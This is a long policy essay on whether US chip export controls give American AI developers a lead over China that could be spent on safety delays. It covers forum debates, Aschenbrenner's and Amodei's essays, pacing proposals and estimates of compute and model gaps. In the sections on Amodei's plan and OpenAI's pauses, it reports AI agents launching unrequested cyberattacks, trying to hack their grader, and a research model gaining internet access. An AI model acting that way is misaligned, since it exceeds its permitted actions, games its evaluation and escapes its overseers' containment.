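In May 2023, Jacobin accused longtermists of pushing for a new cold war. A forum member shared the article and asked how effective altruists could work for AI safety while also trying to prevent a great-power war. Much of the discussion was about who counted as a longtermist, but the most detailed reply was about whether the controls had worked.

One commenter rejected Jacobin's claims that the rule had devastated supply chains and failed to slow Chinese research. China had perhaps 10% of the chip market or less, and the controls did not stop factories elsewhere from producing. Most factories had spare capacity because demand was weak. Jacobin had also blamed the controls for both a shortage of chips and a glut, and the commenter thought both charges were false. Nvidia could still sell weakened chips to China, but the gap between those and the best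 chips would grow.

The same commenter thought the controls were working but accepted one of the main objections to them, agreeing with Jacobin that they had increased tension between China and the West and finding this "fairly concerning". Jacobin repeated that objection in February 2024, arguing that effective altruism had done its most serious damage by escalating economic hostility towards China, while most American critics concentrated on its influence at home.

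### The Manhattan Project proposal

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as smart as humans or smarter. In the Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong reported that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. Larks (2024) shared the story in a forum post with the same title, and commenters soon began discussing whether effective altruists were partly to blame.

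A user called sapphire had spent the day crying about the proposal and thought the movement had contributed to it. Michael Dickens also thought the proposal was very bad but did not feel that he had contributed to it. Several people mentioned Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* had urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written it without the movement's ideas and mentors. Others in the thread blamed the basic message of AI safety. They argued that after years of hearing that superintelligence was close and immensely powerful, some people were bound to ignore the warnings and try to build it first. The reply was that the message seemed true and that the alternative was to lie.

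Karthik Tadepalli thought the export controls were enough to start an arms race, because imposing them was a declaration of hostility and would force the American and Chinese economies apart, leaving each country with less to lose and more to gain from racing. He concluded that people in AI policy who backed the controls must find an arms race acceptable. That does not quite follow, because a supporter might believe the race had already begun, a possibility Tadepalli allowed for, or might hope that a large enough American lead would end it.

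Habryka did not go as far, but said he had thought "at the time" that the work on export controls was bad and likely to make an arms race worse. His only comment in Clare's 2022 thread was about paywall-free links to articles, so the evidence for his early opposition is his own memory. He also recalled people celebrating the controls as a great success for effective altruist policy work. This was one reason he came to expect such work to do more harm than good, but the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement, affected him more.

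In a separate discussion of the proposal, forum members disagreed about what CSET had stood for. One remembered it as firmly against escalation, and said that under Matheny its researchers had shown that Chinese AI was less advanced than many people in Washington believed. Effective altruists had helped, this member said, because they thought false fears would feed an arms race. Another member considered the export controls a central example of hawkishness and a natural forerunner of the commission's proposal, since their main purpose was to beat China at AI. The first replied that some supporters had liked the controls because they set China back without speeding up American AI.

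The record partly supports each memory, since CSET's papers were milder than the rule its former staff helped to plan. A forum member who went through the commission's list of witnesses found that CSET was the only organisation close to effective altruism. CSET had supplied two testimonies, and on a quick reading neither clearly favoured nor opposed an arms race.

Some participants suspected that views in Washington and on the forum had diverged. One had heard many attendees at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas express very hawkish opinions, even though they worried about existential risk. Another suggested that people who work in Washington are heavily penalized for saying both that AI will be extremely powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it.

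In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark attacked the broader strategy of having the United States and its allies reach AGI before China. He said this strategy was gaining support among AI safety people as well as national security officials. He attributed the name "entente" to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and to the RAND Corporation, which Matheny had led since leaving the White House.

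## How is a longer American lead supposed to make AI safer?

People who favour an entente reply to Tegmark that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down without losing its lead. In 2017 Bostrom had made the same point about research teams, and people who defend the export controls on AI-risk grounds apply it to countries. Their argument has four premises.

1. The controls slow Chinese developers without speeding up American ones.
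2. American developers can then delay a dangerous system by up to the length of their lead and still not fall behind.
3. They will use the delay for safety work.
4. That work makes a catastrophe less likely.

If any of these is false, the controls may still have military or commercial value, but they don't make AI safer in this way. Some writers on AI strategy call the plan "burning the lead", an apt name because a developer can use each month of the lead only once.

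The controls may also change how fast American developers move. When chips are scarce, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China goes to another customer, often an American one. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025) counts this in the controls' favour in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He repeats a comparison with selling Saturn V rockets to the Russians during the space race, when every rocket sold would have left one fewer for America.

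If he is right, the controls lengthen the lead both by speeding up American companies and by slowing down Chinese ones, but these are not equally useful for safety. Suppose an American company would finish a dangerous system in January and a Chinese one in October. If extra chips let the American company finish in December, its lead grows from nine months to ten, but the Chinese company still finishes in October. The American company gets an extra month to study its finished system, but no more time overall before the Chinese system arrives.

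### How long can the leader wait?

A leader that delays has to watch everyone behind it, and Chinese developers may not be the closest. The usable delay is the gap to the nearest rival that will not also wait:

usable delay = the smallest gap among the rivals that keep working

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the leading American company is two months ahead of its closest American rival. Suppose also that the best Chinese company would be five months behind the leader without export controls and nine months behind with them.

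| Who agrees to wait | Usable delay without controls | Usable delay with controls |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company alone | 2 months | 2 months |
| All American companies | 5 months | 9 months |

The controls set the Chinese company back by four months, but a leader that delays alone gains nothing from this, because its American rival would overtake it first. The leader can use the four months only if the American companies wait together. If the American rival were seven months behind, the controls would raise the leader's usable delay from five months to seven, so two of the four months would still be wasted. If the Chinese and American developers all agreed to wait, neither rival would limit the delay, and the leader would have to watch only for developers outside the agreement.

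A cautious company would wait for less time than the table allows. If it used all nine months, it would finish level with its Chinese rival, so it would probably want to keep some of the lead. It would also have to estimate the gap from outside, and if the gap could be anywhere from five to thirteen months, a company determined not to lose first place would plan on five. If Chinese spies stole the finished model, the gap would fall to almost nothing, however much the controls had limited China's supply of chips.

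The usable delay might be longer than this. *America First*, an essay on Substack, raises the possibility that Chinese models depend so much on what American companies release that a slowdown in America would slow China too. Coordination among American laboratories might then be enough to slow the frontier and keep the lead. Suppose a third of a Chinese company's progress comes from copying published American capabilities. If American companies stop releasing new ones, the Chinese company moves at two-thirds of its normal speed and needs 13.5 months to close a nine-month gap. The essay describes the dependence as speculation without much evidence, and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

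The safety argument also assumes that there is only one kind of lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critique by a writer on education and AI, lists a dozen areas in which a country can lead, from cyber defence to factory robots, and points out that one country need not lead in all of them. An American company could have the best model while Chinese factories, schools and hospitals make more use of AI. The safety argument depends on a lead in the most capable models, since those are the systems a developer would hold back. A lead in chips helps only as far as it produces a lead in those models.

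### Aschenbrenner's margin for safety

The longest argument that a lead would make AI safer is in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series of June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research itself within a few years and to compress many years of progress into one or less. Developers would then have to solve new safety problems every few weeks. A company could slow down at the most dangerous point only if it was far enough ahead of its Chinese rivals to give up part of its lead. He thought it would matter enormously whether the lead was one or two years or only one or two months.

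Aschenbrenner put more weight on preventing theft than on export controls, because a rival that stole a model just before that acceleration would wipe out the lead overnight. He also predicted that the US government would eventually bring the leading laboratories into a single national project. In the example above, this would remove the American rival two months behind, so the project could delay for as long as its lead over China allowed. His argument therefore addresses domestic competition, but it depends on the government wanting to run the project and being willing to hold it back.

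Critics on LessWrong objected to how Aschenbrenner framed the choice. In the discussion under *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, one side argued for racing in case AI turns out to be controllable, even if the chance of disaster was 95%. The other side replied that the United States could try to stop China from endangering the world without creating the same danger at home, so its options weren't limited to building a doomsday weapon or watching a rival build one.

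Export controls could serve that third option as well as they serve a race. A government that wanted nobody to build superintelligence might still deny chips to a country it could not regulate. But it would also have to keep its own companies from building it, which the controls do not do.

### From military power to a buffer

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* defended the controls in January 2025, days after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had led many people to conclude that they were useless. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's results roughly fit the existing trend of falling costs, and that companies would spend the savings on training still better models. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get those chips, both countries would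 have such systems; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while.

In that essay, he argued for the controls on military grounds. He feared China could match America in AI and then put more of its talent and industry into military uses. He also thought a temporary lead might become permanent, because powerful AI would help build its successors. Someone who believes this has reason to keep the controls but not to slow down, since every month of waiting risks giving up a permanent advantage. The essay supports the claim that the controls lengthen the lead, but he does not explain in it why anyone would use that lead for safety.

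In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* proposed slowing autocracies for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarized his position as a demand that democracies move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, with chip controls among the means. Taking more care uses up some of the lead, and Amodei wanted to beat the autocracies comfortably, so he could not have meant democracies to use the whole buffer this way.

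### What do safety rules cost?

Opponents of AI regulation often say that safety rules would let China win the AI race. Alexander tried to work out how much of the American lead those rules would use up.

He started from an estimate that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he took to mean a lead of one to two years. (The next section compares this with measurements of the lead.) The safety bills under discussion in 2025, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would mostly make the largest companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar tests, had annual budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million, and he allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same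 work. He guessed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to the cost.

People at AI companies told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested an estimate of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and location checks on chips, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next. With the total at 2%, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best would be able to train one about 9.8 times as large.

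His figures can be converted into time. If a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, and the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, a 2% increase in cost shortens it by three to six days. Alexander compared this with the effect of selling American AI chips to China. He cited projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which America adds 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggles chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the government allows direct sales. On the same assumptions, a fall in the overall ratio from ten to two would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months. He therefore found it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including the White House adviser David Sacks, wanted to sell the chips.

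This is a strong reply to anyone who opposes a disclosure law because of China. It is weaker support for the claim that the controls provide more time for safety. The United States could accept rules that cause a few days' delay with a much smaller lead, including the twofold one that Alexander considered a disaster, so those rules don't depend on the controls. Alexander wants a large lead mostly because he wants the United States to win. He wrote that people who care about safety "actually want to win the race with China" because they take superintelligence seriously and don't want dictators to have it.

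He also recognised that the worry about China would become relevant if stricter future rules slowed American AI substantially at a time when China had solved its chip shortage, which he thought likely in the 2030s. A deliberate delay of several months is one of these stricter rules, and his figure of 1–2% does not include it. In discussing a complete stop to AI development, he noted that most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

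Alexander thought some safety measures might even lengthen the lead. Laws that make companies protect their models from theft would also keep out Chinese spies, and tags that report a chip's location would make smuggling harder. He also suggested that visible American concern about safety could strengthen the people in China who want their government to be careful. These effects are plausible, but he did not estimate how large any of them would be.

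### Amodei's plan to slow down

For several years, the lead-time argument was about what American companies would do at some later date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on his personal website on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) said that the date had come and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, OpenAI had disclosed in August that a swarm of its AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

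Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei did not propose that anyone stop training models.

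Bauschard reports that Amodei's plan follows the lead-time argument in limiting how far democracies can slow down to the size of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei paired the slowdown with tighter controls for the same reason. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony.

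Amodei also said what the extra time would be used for, which earlier versions of the argument had mostly left vague. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could do these things, so researchers could learn from them how training goes wrong. He believed that spending one or two extra years on alignment before models reached a critical level could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

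If that is correct, a lead is most valuable once models are worth studying, and the head start that American companies had in 2023 helped safety only if some of it remained by then. A control that delayed China by a year in 2023 but let it catch up by 2026 would have achieved nothing that Amodei wanted.

Not everyone at Anthropic was so confident about what extra time would achieve. A few days earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, had written on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. In the same post, reproduced in Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026), he said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". More time could help it find one, but without a plan nobody can say whether a year is enough. Extra time could also be used for more than technical work. Amodei wanted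 time for public debate, and Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observed that most institutions, including governments, could not keep up with AI.

Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead, but also that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If American companies delay by a year while Chinese companies work at their usual speed, the lead shrinks by a year. Both claims can be true only if something delays the Chinese companies by about as much. Tighter controls might delay them, and so might an agreement with Beijing or having fewer American models to learn from.

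Bauschard accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but he also objected that Amodei had not shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. Amodei described AI that could escape human control when he wrote about accidents, yet assumed that the same AI would obey whichever government owned it when he wrote about China. Amodei did mention the danger of accidents in China, writing that projects linked to the Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". But the incident that alarmed him happened at an American company, and he said that milder ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, so his essay gives weak support to the idea that an American lead would be safe.

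### Would the companies use the time for safety?

Amodei's essay drew support within hours, according to an Axios report cited by Mok. It appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, posted that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and that evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct although the details needed work. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter. Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had opposed slowing down.

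This is the most encouraging event so far for the worked example, because it brought together the companies that would have to wait for one another. Companies can easily agree in public, but a joint delay would be difficult to arrange. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

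Dave Karpf (2026), who studies the writings of technology executives, doubted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that such companies should set their own pace at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect the leader's position if the leader helps write the rules. Amodei's sincerity does not remove this concern, because his investors would have the same interests either way.

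Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, four days before the essay, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, the other leading company. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". If he was right, a longer lead over China had not yet led either company to slow down.

The same pressure exists in China. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in a blog post of 13 September, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), that if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies' models would still develop. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu was thinking about his own job, which he expected AI to take over, but a company with a competitor two months behind could make much the same argument.

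### November's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the proposal into an outline for legislation. The legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give evaluators access. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and let the government slow frontier AI development as a whole. Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

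This is the first of these proposals whose delay can be compared with a lead measured in months. One wait of 60 to 90 days is modest, but the rule would apply again with each big improvement. Three 90-day waits would use up the nine-month lead in the example if Chinese developers carried on as before. The limit would bind all American companies equally, so the law would address domestic competition, and the remaining concern would be the lead over China.

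In the same essay, Amodei described the international part of his plan as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answered the worry about China by saying that the United States had other ways to slow China down and was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He backed three chip bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

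Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supported the bills and agreed that America had room to take the precautions. He was less impressed by Anthropic's overall strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The company shows that careful practices can succeed, and competitors copy them. Amodei wrote that this works better for the company in front, but conceded that being in front also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz took this to mean that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence to set an example, which encouraged others to race too. He also thought the example was still far from adequate.

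That objection also applies to the lead-time argument. If a company needs to stay ahead to influence others, it always has a reason to put off using up its lead.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported that month in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The length of a delay would depend on evidence of safety rather than the size of anyone's lead, so companies could have to wait longer than the US lead over China allows.

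### What Washington agreed to

A joint American delay depends on the government, and President Trump did not want one. In the week after Amodei's first essay, he posted repeatedly about winning the AI race. Leavy (2026) sided with him in an opinion article, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorised access. Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety and endorsed a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive,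 noting in November that the accord recommended steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators. Audits could make it easier to check compliance with a later agreement to wait, but they do not slow AI development by themselves.

Trump had meanwhile hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the two governments had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump went no further than this and rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported after the accord. By the end of September, the heads of the main American laboratories had said they wanted to slow down, but the government, whose support they needed, had chosen neither a joint American delay nor one shared with China.

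### Has anyone spent the lead?

A delay should count as a use of the lead only if it slows the development of stronger systems, makes time for safety work, and is possible because the nearest rivals are some way behind. Two pauses at OpenAI come closest to meeting these conditions.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August 2026. It stopped some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it now trained its frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of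 an order to halt.

Both pauses did interrupt frontier development, and the second led to better containment. They are some evidence that a leading American company will stop for safety when something goes wrong. No known source ties either pause to the lead over China. The September pause followed a containment failure that OpenAI would have had to fix whether a Chinese competitor was one month behind or twelve months behind. Its managers may have found the decision easier because they felt secure about China, but they have not said so.

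Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its safety mission. Mowshowitz thought this was true only some of the time. A commercial lead is a lead over OpenAI and Google, so a company that gives up some of it shows a willingness to wait that does not depend on how far behind China is.

The government imposed one delay itself. In June 2026, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. This held back the use of finished models, but Anthropic could have kept developing new ones. None of these interruptions lasted as long as a month, so each would have fit within the two-month gap between American rivals in the example, where export controls make no difference.

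## How large a lead have the controls produced?

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and its best models are seven or eight months ahead of China's. Huawei's best AI chip does arithmetic about half as fast as a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. These figures measure the whole American lead, and the export controls account for an unknown part of it. The controls have also changed so often that it is hard to tell which version a given assessment covers.

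### What was in force, and when

In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. By then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models.

A month later, just before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended the limits on AI chips to most of the world. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that countries such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, or up to twice as many if they adopted American chip controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how trusted American firms, and some allied ones, could avoid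 the caps by getting a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere except in countries under a US arms embargo.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The October 2023 revision still required a licence for exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China, and in guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters to keep applying. The title of a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, sums up that reminder.

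Policy on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 limits, changed faster. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration halted sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. That autumn, Chinese regulators barred companies from buying the chip, according to the Institute for Progress.

On 8 December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The following month, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. By 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions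 needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports of those chips had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that shipments had stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

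The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Khan had described this loophole in January 2021. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get licences.

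In December 2026, a Chinese company could in principle get an H200 under licence, but Nvidia was not shipping any. Licence applications for newer chips still faced a presumption of denial. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 20 November that the older chips needed no further restrictions.

### The gap in chipmaking

SMIC was already mass-producing 14 nm chips and shipping some 7 nm-class chips when the October 2022 rule came out. It now makes 7 nm-class chips in volume. Epoch AI puts the density of SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips.

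Khan and Flynn counted a doubling of density as one generation, and in 2021 Khan put China three generations behind. By that measure, SMIC is now only one behind. This understates SMIC's lag, because density now grows much more slowly from node to node. TSMC's next major process, due in 2028, will probably be only about a tenth denser than its current one. Still, the controls have not widened the density gap.

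The controls have made advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce in China. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC's engineers have to expose each fine layer several times with older immersion tools, which lowers output and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI expects this method to take SMIC no further than a 5 nm equivalent before 2030. Khan and Flynn had wanted to withhold the immersion tools as well.

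Fabs have not closed for lack of foreign repairs, as some researchers expected they would. But nobody has tested the researchers' full plan, because the October 2022 rule bound only American engineers.

CSET's 2021 forecast that China would need at least a decade to make commercial extreme ultraviolet machines has held up so far. A Chinese machine in a working fab before 2031 would prove it wrong. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese-made machines are unlikely to be ready until after 2030, but this agreement doesn't confirm CSET's forecast.

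The gap is much wider for finished AI chips, where Huawei is China's leading designer. Epoch AI estimates output in H100-equivalents, counting each chip as its arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, but they are so much weaker that their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%. The real gap is probably larger, since Huawei's software is less mature and its customers get less out of each chip.

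Even this output depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Of the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026, Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM, 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese firms can make more easily, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its 2028 output could be about 1% of Nvidia's.

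Estimates of Chinese chip production vary widely. American officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure. Part of the difference may be foreign-made processors, which the officials would have left out if they were counting only what Chinese fabs could produce.

Chris McGuire, who helped plan the 2022 rule, is more pessimistic about Huawei than Epoch AI is. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures do not support that, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. McGuire must have started from a much lower estimate of Huawei's output.

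### The gap in compute

A country's compute includes the chips it imports as well as the ones it makes, so China is much closer to the United States in compute than Huawei is to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. In an earlier count of large AI chip clusters, from May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of their combined performance and China 15%, or about five to one. The two counts use different methods, so the change in the ratio does not show that China fell further behind.

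American compute is also more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is 7% of the nearly 1.2 million at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Concentration matters for training because the chips used to train one model have to be connected.

Much of China's compute arrived in violation of the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the low figure is right, journalists and prosecutors have already found nearly all the smuggling, and if the high figure is right, most of China's compute was smuggled. CNAS (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled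 in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese firms rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 blog post, estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling rather than a likely value. But if the true amount were near it, Chinese companies would be using several times as much compute abroad as they have at home, and national shares of compute would be a poor measure of what they can train.

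ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including some rented compute. As a cross-check, a colleague estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work and got 2.8 million. The check is weak because the colleague already knew the first figure and admits to a good deal of guessing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million.

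Scott Alexander estimated a US lead of one to two years, assuming the US had ten times as much compute as China. On the same logarithmic scale, a sevenfold advantage gives a lead of ten to twenty months. The measured lead in models is shorter than that.

### The gap in models

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability score and uses it to measure how long Chinese developers take to match each American advance. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

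A 2026 US government estimate is similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas, including cybersecurity, software and mathematics, and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model to date, but found that it did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it is reassuring that an independent group reached a similar estimate.

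The gap looks tiny on other measures. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% (Caixin Global, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). This is compatible with a lag of several months, and months are the more useful unit for the argument about buying time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were both released in December 2025, and they scored 144.6 and 152.0 on Epoch AI's index, so DeepSeek was 5% behind. But OpenAI's smaller o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April, which puts DeepSeek almost eight months behind.

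The lag may have shortened in 2026. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). In May, Epoch AI had found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Epoch AI did not compare countries, but DeepSeek and Moonshot both release their models as open weights.

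A seven-month lead leaves little room for delay. If Chinese developers kept working at their usual speed, it would cover two of the 90-day waits that Amodei proposed, but not three.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the company both sides of the argument cite most. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying AI chips long before the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces the growth of High-Flyer's collection from a single GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. The fund then spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips at the time.

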